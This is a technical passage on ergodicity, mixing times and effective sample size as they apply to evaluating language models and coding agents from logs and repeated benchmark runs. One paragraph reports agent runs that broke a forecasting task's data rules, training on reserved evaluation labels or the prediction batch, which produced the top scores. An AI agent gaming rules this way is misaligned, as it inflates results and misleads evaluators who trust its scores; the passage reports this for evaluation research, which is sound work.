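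Stronger feedback can instead leave a few possible outcomes. In a model of technology adoption that Franchini reviews, each customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers which of two products they bought, and follows the majority with probability $p$. Up to $p=5/6$, the market ends up evenly split. At $p=0.9$, one product ends up with about 85% of the market, and early chance can decide which one.

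### A system that breaks and recovers

Now suppose that an assistant is in a good or a bad state at each step. From the good state it goes bad with probability $a$, and from the bad state it recovers with probability $b$. Since the next state depends only on the current one, this is a *Markov chain*. In the long run, moves into the bad state must balance moves out of it. If $x$ is the long-run share of bad steps, then $(1-x)a=xb$, which gives

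$$x=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the bad state at step $t$. One step later it is $(1-p_t)a+p_t(1-b)$. Subtracting $x$ gives

$$p_{t+1}-x=\lambda\,(p_t-x),\qquad \lambda=1-a-b.$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the long-run share by λ, the *persistence*. The correlation between two steps that lie $k$ apart is $\lambda^k$. Putting these correlations into the variance formula of the previous section gives, for a long run,

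$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+2(\lambda+\lambda^2+\cdots)}=n\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $a=0.01$ and $b=0.02$, a third of all steps are bad in the long run and λ is 0.97. A log of 1,000 steps then gives about as much information as 15 independent observations, because good spells last 100 steps on average and bad spells 50, so the log holds only about seven of each. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points for the bad share, but the true standard error is about 12 points.

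Because the correlation fades with distance, ten times as many steps are worth about ten times as much.

| $a$ | $b$ | λ | Long-run share of bad steps | Effective size of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1/3 in every run | about 15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.9997 | 1/3 in every run | about 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 in every run | not applicable |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the start | 1 |

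If $b=0$, the bad state is an *absorbing state*, one that the process can't leave. Every run ends there and has a long-run bad share of 1, so the runs agree in the long run, as the delivery robots did. But with $a=0.01$, about 60% of runs that start in the good state are still there after 50 steps, so short logs can look very different. The effective sample size isn't meaningful here, because the log records a one-way change rather than fluctuations around a stable average.

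Two absorbing states make the long-run average random. Suppose that at each step a new agent may permanently adopt either a sound routine, with probability 0.03, or a faulty one, with probability 0.01. A quarter of the agents end up with the faulty routine, although all of them started out the same.

If $a=b=0$, the starting state lasts forever, so each run is either always bad or never bad, and $a/(a+b)$ is undefined. But if $a$ and $b$ are equal and slightly above zero, every run has a long-run bad share of 1/2. The long-run bad share therefore depends on whether two very small probabilities are exactly zero, which no one can establish from a finite log.

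### Slow mixing looks like a fixed quantity

The second row of the table shows an ergodic process for which 1,000 steps give hardly more information than one. Its good spells last 10,000 steps on average and its bad spells 5,000. A log of 1,000 steps that begins at a random moment has an 88% chance of containing no switch. Its bad share is then exactly 0 or 1, and the log looks the same as one from a system that never switches.

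The two chains can be compared by their *mixing time*, the smallest number of steps after which the probability of every set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. It is 33 steps for the chain in the first row and about 3,270 for the one in the second. A log shorter than the mixing time largely reflects where the run began. An evaluator who has only such logs faces the same problem with slow mixing as with a fixed quantity, and learns more from one more short log of a different run than from the next few hundred steps of the same run.

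Starting more runs can also mislead if they all begin in the same state. Suppose we start a thousand copies of the slow chain in the good state and record 1,000 steps of each. The average bad share is about 4.5%, with a small standard error, although the long-run share is 33%. The 4.5% figure is right for the first 1,000 steps after a restart but wrong for a service that runs for months without one.

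Language models can mix slowly in this sense. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat the content of a model's context window as the state. When the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. If every token has some chance of coming next, the model can get from any full window to any other, so all runs share the same long-run frequencies. Zekri and colleagues also bound the distance from those frequencies after $n$ steps, for a window of $K$ tokens, by

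$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1},$$

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. For a real model ε is tiny, and the bound says little about any run that could take place.

In their toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, the time needed to reach long-run frequencies depended heavily on the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. It took 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1. At 0.2 the model had not reached them after a million steps. The agent in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* also ran at high temperature. Its map of words is well connected, but that does not show how fast the agent reaches its long-run frequencies, since the slow chain above is fully connected too.

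Larger models also get stuck. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) studies Markov chains built from models that fill in missing words. It finds that at moderate to low temperatures, these chains have "trap states" that last for thousands of steps.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, asks when a model that has begun to repeat a passage will stop. The chance of leaving the loop in one repetition is roughly $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature and Δ is the smallest gap, across the passage, between the model's score for the repeated token and its score for the next-best token. Δ grows as each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the context. If it grew steadily without limit, a run could stay in the loop forever at any temperature. If it levels off, every run leaves eventually, but the expected wait grows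 exponentially with the final gap divided by the temperature.

In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth, and a curve that levels off fitted most loops best. These loops therefore end eventually, but slowly. At a temperature of 0.5, a typical loop outlasts a short text but not one long enough for a thousand repetitions. Farid adds that a common setting, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling, can make a loop absorbing, since the repeated token may be the only one left. This setting also breaks the assumption, used in the proof by Zekri and colleagues, that every token has some chance of being sampled.

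### Estimating the mixing time from one run

An evaluator with a single log wants to know whether the log is long compared with the mixing time. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from one run without knowing any of the chain's parameters. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) sharpened the results in an extended version with the same title.

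The procedure estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each state follows each other state. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the number of visits to a state and not on how fast the chain mixes, so the procedure doesn't have to assume the mixing time it is trying to bound. It then computes the *spectral gap* γ from the estimated probabilities. For the chains in the first two rows of the table, γ is $1-\lambda$. If $\pi_*$ is the long-run share of the rarest state, the mixing time lies between $(1/\gamma-1)\ln 2$ and $(1/\gamma)\ln(4/\pi_*)$. For the faster chain, these bounds are 22 and 83 steps, and the true value is 33.

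Estimating γ to within a constant factor takes a run of $1/(\pi_*\gamma)$ steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For the slow chain this is 10,000 steps, about three times its mixing time. So the method can confirm that a long log is long enough, but it can't measure a mixing time much longer than the log.

Hsu and colleagues use a pair of two-state chains to prove that rare states cause a further difficulty. In both chains, the common state gives way to the rare one with the same small probability per step, say 0.001. The rare state then ends with probability 0.999 per step in one chain and 0.5 in the other. A run of 250 steps that starts in the common state has at least a three-quarters chance of never leaving it, and no calculation can determine from such a run which chain produced it. A log without failures therefore contains no information about how long a failure would last.

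These guarantees also rest on strong assumptions. The chain must have a finite number of states that the observer can see, and constant transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. It must be ergodic, and it must be *reversible*, meaning that in the long run it moves from state $i$ to state $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, drop the reversibility assumption by using a different kind of gap. Wolfer (2019), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory*, also drops it and estimates the mixing time more directly. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) does the same for an average-case version of the mixing time, provided the run is long enough. All three still assume ergodicity, which one run cannot establish,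 as the previous section proved.

For AI systems, the hardest requirement to meet is probably seeing the full state. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions between context windows of GPT-3, a model from 2020, at about $10^{9632}$, so no run could visit more than a tiny fraction of the windows. An evaluator can instead sort steps into a few visible categories, such as good and bad, but the next category may then depend on more than the current one. For example, in a run of Pólya's urn that settles at 90% red, the next draw is red about 90% of the time whatever the last colour was. An evaluator who fits a two-state chain to the colours finds a λ near 0 and wrongly concludes that the process mixes at once. Across runs, the colours of two draws have a correlation of 1/3 however far apart the draws are.

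Wolfer and Kontorovich note that the problem becomes much simpler if the observer can restart the chain from any state. Test environments often allow this, but live services seldom do.

### Averages that disagree for other reasons

An average can mislead even without a fixed quantity or slow mixing. Suppose a provider replaces a model halfway through a log, and the failure rate rises from 5% to 10% for every user. The log's average is 7.5%, which is too low as a forecast for tomorrow. Parallel runs agree with one another at each date because the ensemble average has changed for all of them. Separating the data by date therefore corrects the forecast, but collecting more parallel runs does not.

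A random walk is the running total of independent steps, such as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Peters, in *Reproducibility and weak ergodicity breaking*, warns that the walk's time average appears to settle although it has no limit. After 10,000 steps, the time average typically moves by only about 0.006 per step. Its standard deviation across runs, however, is about 58 at that point and grows to about 577 after a million steps. Birkhoff's theorem does not apply, because a random walk is not stationary. The individual steps are stationary and ergodic, so an analyst can average those instead of the totals.

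Peters also founded *ergodicity economics*, a research programme on decisions whose results compound. Its standard example is a gamble that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round and reaches about 131 times the starting wealth after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so the typical player loses about 5% per round and has about half a percent of their starting wealth left after 100 rounds. About 86% of players have lost money by then, and a few enormous winners account for the high mean.

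Every player of this gamble has the same long-run growth rate, and one long run is enough to estimate it. Expected wealth differs from typical wealth because gains and losses multiply. A failure rate is calculated by adding 0 or 1 for each request, not by multiplying, so the gamble is no evidence that the average over a deployment log is misleading.

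## Experiments on processes whose true behaviour is known

Researchers can check the theory exactly when they write the program that generates the data, because they then know every ergodic component and its probability, and can calculate the best possible prediction after any sequence of outcomes. They cannot do this on a live product, because a single run of an unknown process does not show what other components exist. Several groups have trained small networks on data from such programs to find out whether a network with fixed weights can behave differently, on average, from one run to the next.

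### Text as a mixture of sources

Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, called a source of messages "mixed" if it consists of several ergodic sources, one of which is chosen at random and then produces the entire message. This is the ergodic decomposition applied to messages. Shannon then assumed that sources were ergodic unless he stated otherwise. He listed English as an example of a source but did not call it mixed.

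Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, studied sequences of tosses in which each sequence has its own coin, with a bias drawn from a continuous range. Once the bias is known, the past of a sequence says nothing about its future. To an observer who doesn't know the bias, the past is informative, because both halves come from the same coin. Crutchfield and Marzen measured this shared information for a past of $M$ steps and a future of $N$ steps, and found that it grows as

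$$\frac K2\log\frac{MN}{M+N},$$

where $K$ is the number of continuous quantities fixed for the run, here 1. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, had reached the logarithm earlier by a longer route.

Growth of this kind does not prove that a source is mixed. Crutchfield and Marzen note that some ergodic processes at the onset of chaos show it too. A mixed source also need not show it. With a bag of only two coins, the shared information can never exceed one bit, which is enough to identify the coin. Crutchfield and Marzen mention natural language only in passing, as a case where the shared information seems to grow even faster.

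Riechers and colleagues explicitly extended this idea to text. In their account, a passage belongs to a language, a genre and an author, and a language model narrows these down as it processes the passage.

### Networks trained on a bag of coins

To isolate the effect, Riechers and colleagues used an imaginary bag with an odd number $N$ of coins. Coin $n$ comes up heads with probability $n/(N+1)$, so a bag of three holds coins with biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. For each training sequence, a program drew one coin at random and recorded about 100 tosses of it, but not which coin it was. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each toss from the earlier ones.

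If coin $c$ has bias $p_c$, a particular sequence of $\ell$ tosses with $k$ heads has probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_\ell)=\frac1N\sum_{c=1}^{N}p_c^{\,k}(1-p_c)^{\ell-k}.$$

The best prediction of the next toss follows by dividing the probability of the sequence with one more head by the probability of the sequence so far:

$$P(\text{heads}\mid k\text{ heads in }\ell)=\sum_{c=1}^{N}p_c\;\frac{p_c^{\,k}(1-p_c)^{\ell-k}}{\sum_{c'}p_{c'}^{\,k}(1-p_{c'})^{\ell-k}}.$$

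The fraction is the probability that coin $c$ produced the tosses so far. With three coins, each starts with probability 1/3. Suppose that 8 of the first 10 tosses are heads. The coin with bias 3/4 now has probability 86%, the fair coin 13% and the remaining coin about 0.1%. The chance of heads on the next toss is therefore 72%. The network's weights do not change as it reads the tosses. Training has already fixed the list of coins, and the tosses in the context only change the probability of each one.

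Riechers and colleagues measured the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the toss that came up. Nobody can predict a fair coin with an average loss below $\ln 2\approx0.693$. A network trained on the whole bag has exactly this loss on the first toss, because the biases are symmetric around 1/2 and so the right prediction for the mixture is also right for the fair coin. If the first toss comes up heads, the network gives more weight to the coins that favour heads. This is a mistake when the coin is fair, so the loss rises. It falls again only after enough tosses to make clear that the early imbalance was chance.

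For a very large bag, the best prediction is $(k+1)/(\ell+2)$. The formulas then give the following excess loss relative to somebody who knows the coin.

| Tosses seen | Excess loss on the fair coin | Excess loss averaged over all coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Averaged over all coins, the excess always falls as the context grows, and for long contexts it is close to $1/(2\ell)$. Doubling the number of tosses seen therefore roughly halves the excess that remains from uncertainty about the coin. Summing $1/(2\ell)$ over a whole sequence gives about $\frac12\ln\ell$, the same logarithm that Crutchfield and Marzen derived for one fixed quantity. If the bag holds only a few coins, the excess eventually shrinks exponentially, because the tosses soon rule out all but one of them.

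The trained transformers followed these curves, including the initial rise on the fair coin. Without a special marker at the start of each sequence, they could not fit the first few positions even roughly.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested whether networks also learn the contents of the bag, which no single run can reveal. They trained one network on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both then predicted the same new tosses of 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with 2.290 by exact calculation (a bit is 0.693 of the units in the table). The networks could learn the bag's contents because they were trained on a great many runs.

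Feder and Urbanke also tested what happens when the hidden quantity changes. They trained a network on tokens with two parts, each following its own Markov chain, and kept the transition probabilities constant within every training sequence. In the test, they replaced one or both sets of probabilities after 256 tokens without any signal. For an ideal predictor designed for a constant source, replacing both sets should add twice as much loss as replacing one. They predicted an extra 0.345 bits per token after 1,024 tokens and measured 0.350. So a network trained only on fixed quantities keeps using outdated evidence long after the quantity has changed.

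### Mr. Wonka and Mr. Dursley

Identifying a coin from the bag takes many flips, because any of the coins could have produced any sequence. Riechers and colleagues built a second source whose components can be distinguished by a single word. Its sequences consist mostly of the filler words "something" and "blah", with an occasional "Mr." and surname. The surname is always Wonka in half of the sequences and always Dursley in the other half.

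At the first "Mr.", the best prediction gives each name a probability of 1/2, and from the second "Mr." onwards the name is certain. A two-layer transformer learned to predict almost exactly this way, with low confidence at the first "Mr." and high confidence at later ones. The ability appeared quite suddenly during training, at the stage when such networks typically form *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. A recurrent network, an older design that cannot form induction heads, reached a very similar loss at each position, so the behaviour does not depend on that mechanism.

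The name never varies within a sequence, so the intraclass correlation is 1 and a thousand names from one text are worth one observation.

### When a network reads its own tosses

In all of these tests the tosses or words came from outside. If a perfectly trained coin network instead read tosses drawn from its own predictions, the probability of generating a particular sequence would be

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})=P(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

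which is the mixture formula again. Generated sequences therefore have the same law as the training data, and each of those settles at the bias of one coin. With three coins in the bag, a third of the runs would drift to 25% heads, a third to 50% and a third to 75%, and each would stay there. As in Pólya's urn, which is the limit of this process for a very large bag, chance in the early tosses decides where a run ends up.

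For three coins the between-run variance is 1/24 and the total variance is 1/4, so $\rho=\frac16$. An endless run would estimate the network's average across runs no better than one toss from each of six separate runs.

This is a deduction, since Riechers and colleagues measured prediction, not self-generation. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) use de Finetti's theorem to make the same argument for any model whose predictions ignore the order of past outcomes. They add that an ordinary transformer does not automatically ignore order.

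*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test of non-ergodicity. Baker and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences that each had a new hidden parameter. One network learned from biased coins and another from Markov chains. They then generated 5,000 unprompted sequences of 2,000 tokens from each network and measured the frequencies in each sequence. If all runs of the coin network had shared one long-run average, the frequencies would have clustered within about one percentage point of it. Instead, Baker and colleagues used the frequencies to recover the spread of biases in the training data, and checked the result against the known distribution. They also sampled from the exact prediction rule, which separates the network's errors from the noise of finite sequences.

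A run may not keep its bias forever, because a real network can read only a limited number of tokens. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) and Zekri and colleagues both show that a limited context can eventually bring all runs to the same long-run frequencies.

We can use the coin network to estimate roughly how long that takes. Suppose its predictions use only the last $K$ tosses and give heads a probability of $(k+1)/(K+2)$, where $k$ is the number of heads among them. The added 1 and 2 pull each prediction slightly towards 1/2. In the full urn this pull weakens as tosses accumulate, but here it stays constant because old tosses drop out. For large $K$, a run's lean towards heads or tails fades over roughly $K^2/4$ tosses. That is about 2,500 tosses with a window of 100, and 2.5 billion with a window of 100,000. Every run has a long-run average of 1/2, but in any log of ordinary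 length, the network with the larger window would look as if each run had its own coin.

### Models that nobody trained on coins

General-purpose language models only partly resemble these ideal predictors. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed such models sequences of biased coin flips. The models broadly updated as probability theory requires, but many started with a preference for one side. *BayesBench* (2026) tracked models' estimates over 100 flips of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while those of larger models often became too confident and moved towards 0 or 1.

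Errors like these could matter much more when a model generates flips than when it predicts them, though neither study tested this. An overconfident model that treated its own flips as evidence would exaggerate every early imbalance between heads and tails, and might end up producing nearly all heads or nearly all tails. If a model always pulled its estimates towards 1/2, however long the sequence, the share of heads in each run would return to 1/2 and the runs would agree with one another.

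The coin experiments also cannot show how large the differences between runs are in deployed systems, because the experimenter sets their size by choosing the coins. A bag with biases of 0.49 and 0.51 would give a ρ of 0.0004, and one long run would provide as much information as up to 2,500 independent tosses. The experiments do establish that a network with fixed weights can carry information specific to the run, and that it learns to do so whenever this helps it predict the training data.

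### A looser use of "non-ergodic"

In *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, Marín (2025) makes the much broader claim to have proved that language models are non-ergodic, and uses this to explain *emergent abilities*, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Marín gives the standard definition of ergodicity, but most of the argument concerns *path dependence*, which is a different property. The next token depends on the earlier ones, and the same words in a different order lead to different predictions.

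Path dependence is compatible with ergodicity. The assistant that breaks and recovers depends on its previous state at every step, yet all its runs have the same long-run share of bad steps. The same can hold for a language model with a limited context. Marín comes closer to the definition of non-ergodicity by remarking that the characters and setting chosen at the start of a story limit everything that follows. A setting that lasted for the whole run would be a fixed quantity, but the paper doesn't measure whether it lasts.

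The experiments tested three models, GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, on high-school mathematics questions from a standard multiple-choice test. All three have between 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, so comparing them gives little information about what happens as models grow. Marín labelled the questions easy, medium or hard by their position in the dataset, with 90 in each group. Guessing among the four answers would get about 25%, but the best group score was 20% for GPT-2 XL and 8.9% for OPT, and it is hard to see a sudden gain in ability in scores that low.

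To test path dependence, Marín shuffled the answer choices of 30 questions and compared the models' solutions before and after. The number of steps in a solution differed by 0.29 to 0.45 on average, depending on the model. But the models picked their words partly at random, so two attempts at an unshuffled question would also have differed, and the reported results do not show by how much. Shuffling also changes the prompt, so Marín compared two processes rather than two runs of the same one. Testing the claim against the definition would require many long runs of one model from one prompt, with the same quantity averaged over each run.

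## Experiments that repeat an agent run under fixed settings

The coin experiments did not show how much the runs of a real agent differ. To measure this, researchers run the agent repeatedly with the same model, prompt and settings. Most of these experiments record one score per run, so they show how much the runs differ but not why.

### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues collected their 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. Automatic tests check whether the fix works. The researchers combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures into twelve configurations, and ran each one through the whole benchmark ten times. A *benchmark run* is one attempt at each of the 500 tasks, and its score is the share of tasks the agent solves.

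Evaluators usually publish the score of a single benchmark run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent configuration ten times and found that the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. They calculate that, at the median standard deviation, detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about 9 benchmark runs of each agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes about 36.

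The standard deviation was still 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, where a model always picks the token it scores highest and repeated attempts should be identical. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests a server is handling. This occasionally changes which token scores highest.

One changed token can change everything after it. When the coding model DeepSWE-preview repeated a task with the scaffold nano-agent, its attempts typically first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. Another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the same 93 tokens at the start of two temperature 0 attempts at a task in the web framework Django. In one attempt, it then went straight to a particular file and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and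 solved the task.

Two attempts generated by random sampling will soon differ in wording even if both are certain to succeed, so early divergence alone does not prove that the first few tokens decide the outcome. A direct test would restart many attempts from each of the two versions, just after they first differ, and compare how often they succeed.

Repeated attempts also show how much an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so 37.4% had mixed results. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. If it always solved certain tasks and never the others, both figures would be 34.4%. The observed results fall between these two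 cases.

### Do the tasks in one benchmark run share a fixed quantity?

If an overloaded server made an agent worse at everything for a day, the overload would affect all 500 results from that day. Adding more tasks would not average out the effect, because the server's state would be the same throughout the benchmark run.

The spread of the scores provides a check. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of solving task $i$, and $\bar p$ the average of these chances. If the results within a benchmark run are independent, the variance of its score is

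$$\frac{1}{500^2}\sum_{i=1}^{500}p_i(1-p_i)\;\le\;\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{500}.$$

The two sides are equal only if all tasks are equally hard. A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to the left side. With $\bar p=0.344$, the right side gives a maximum standard deviation of 2.1 points. A shared factor would add variance and could push the standard deviation above this maximum. The observed standard deviation was 1.5 points, and the other eleven configurations also stayed below their maximums.

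This is a weak test, because the spread without a shared factor may be well below the ceiling. The five-try results allow a sharper one. Write $q=p(1-p)$ for a task. Five tries give a mixture of successes and failures with probability

$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5=5q(1-q).$$

The average of $5q(1-q)$ over the tasks is 0.374, so the average of $q(1-q)$ is 0.0748. Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1/4, its average must lie between about 0.081 and 0.100. Dividing that average by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The same calculation works for Devstral-2, a larger coding model, which solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five tries and 49.1% in all five.

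| Agent | Average score | Ceiling | Expected if tasks are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 2.1 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 2.2 points | 1.1 to 1.2 points | 1.1 points |

Both observed values are about what independent tasks would produce, so there is no sign of a shared factor. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For DeepSWE-preview, the 95% interval is about 1.0 to 2.7 points, so a shared factor could still have a standard deviation of up to about 2.4 points. Although ρ would then be less than 0.003, even a benchmark run with unlimited tasks would estimate the agent's average no more precisely than about 400 independent attempts.

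In a smaller experiment with similar results, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran the same coding agent five times through 32 scenarios. It passed the automatic checks every time in 15 scenarios, failed every time in one, and had mixed results in 16. If the scenarios are independent, these counts imply that the pass rate has a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. The benchmark's overall index averages the pass rate with five other scores, so variation in the pass rate alone would give the index a standard deviation of about 1.05 points. The observed standard deviation of the index was 0.94 points.

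No large shared factor turned up, which isn't surprising because these agents start each task afresh, with no notes from earlier ones. Only outside conditions, such as the time of day, could link the tasks. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for nearly three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, which is roughly 2% of the variance in single answers. The rhythms moved the average score by 14% of the full scale from peak to trough.

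If other tasks respond in the same way, all the tasks in a benchmark run that finishes in an hour would share that hour's conditions. Tasks in a run that lasted for months would not, because weekly averages barely varied. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the variation may arise because providers switch to cheaper computation when demand is high, but they did not test this. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview on their own hardware, where other customers could not interfere. They reached Devstral-2 through its maker's servers, and its scores still varied no more than they would if the tasks were independent.

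Time and memory limits are another possible cause, since a slow machine can make an agent run out of time on many tasks at once. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, has new limits, which its maintainers set after testing the tasks with generous resources. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors.

None of these comparisons can detect a factor that stayed the same in all the repeated runs, such as the model's weights.

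### Fifty-two runs on one task

When each setting is run only once, a change that has no effect can look like an improvement or a loss. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which several agents work together to identify rare diseases. Its experiments removed, one at a time, agents that act only after the system has ranked the possible diseases and so cannot affect the ranking. The share of 624 patients whose correct disease was ranked first still moved by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, because every rerun produced a new ranking. In one comparison, the result changed for 57 patients. If each of those changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the score would typically move by 1.2 points.

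Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured this kind of variation on a single task with many more runs. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it can run 40 experiments to improve it. The final score is the probability that the delivered program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scores 0.7148. The study paired each of three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

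Scores from repeated runs of the same agent and model typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The average scores of the six agent-model pairings spanned only 0.0095, so a single run's score depended more on chance than on the choice of agent and model. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings that used the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

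For two groups with standard deviation $s$ and a true difference $d$, the number of runs needed in each is about

$$\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of $s=0.0104$, 39 runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.0067 at the 5% level. That was the widest gap between agents on one model. On another model the widest gap was 0.0039, which takes 113 runs of each agent to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked these gaps after seeing the results, so a comparison planned in advance might need more runs.

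Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained their program on labelled data that the rules reserved for evaluation, and the other five computed features from the same batch of flights they had to predict. Without these ten runs, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695, but the range of the six averages hardly changes. An evaluator who looks only at averages could therefore miss the rule-breaking. At this rate, a set of ten runs would contain no rule-breaking about 72% of the time.

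Each run in the study also delivers a program that then stays fixed. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka trained a delivered program again from scratch, its score changed by only about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the standard deviation between runs. A team that uses one of these programs has a single sample of the agent's output, and even a year of predictions from it will not show how good the agent's other programs are.

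Much of what set the programs apart was specific to the 2006 flights. Within a pairing, the programs' scores on two sets of flights from 2006 ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. On flights from 2007, the same programs' scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with their 2006 scores, and the standard deviation between runs fell to 0.0060.

### Intraclass correlation with tasks as the groups

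*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports intraclass correlations for agents, though these may not be the ρ that an evaluator needs. Agents made 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The correlations ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest.

The formula is the same as for ρ, but the groups are questions instead of runs. A high value means that the agent reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. A low value means that the same question often gives different results. If $Y_{ij}$ is the result of trial $j$ on question $i$, the underlying model is

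$$Y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the question and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A factor shared by all questions in one pass through the benchmark would need a further term, $\beta_j$. Without that term, the model counts any such factor as noise. So an intraclass correlation of 0.774 between trials of one question tells an evaluator nothing about whether whole runs have different averages.

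The intraclass correlation helps estimate how well the agent would do on new questions of the same kind, because it affects the margin of error. GPT-5 made 64 attempts at each of 86 medium-difficulty questions, or 5,504 in total. If all these attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.745, the design effect is 48, so the attempts provide only as much information as about 115 independent ones, and the margin is 9 points. Mustahsan and colleagues report an interval of about this width, from 44.9% to 63.5%.

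### A billion simulated agents

In some repeated experiments, the runs hardly differ. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) simulates how opinions spread through a social network. The best-connected 200 million agents are influencers, and the other 800 million can change their opinion when an influencer speaks to them. In five runs on the claim that the Earth is flat, the shares of agents who agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral were almost the same. Over 100 rounds, the standard deviation between runs never exceeded 0.006% of the average share.

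The five runs used different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so different influencers spoke in each round. Their agreement would mean little if they had all used the same seed. Guan and colleagues held the seed constant only in a separate test with one million agents, where half of the interactions were determined by live calls to a language model and the spread reached 0.34%.

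Population size explains most of these figures. If 800 million agents each hold one of three opinions independently and with equal probability, chance alone makes each share vary by about 0.005% of its value. With 800,000 agents, it varies by about 0.16%. Guan and colleagues attribute the larger spread in the smaller test to the live model calls, but making the population a thousand times smaller would alone raise the relative spread about 32-fold, and the observed increase was 38-fold to 56-fold.

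As in a Pólya urn that starts with many balls, a lucky early draw has little effect among a billion opinions.

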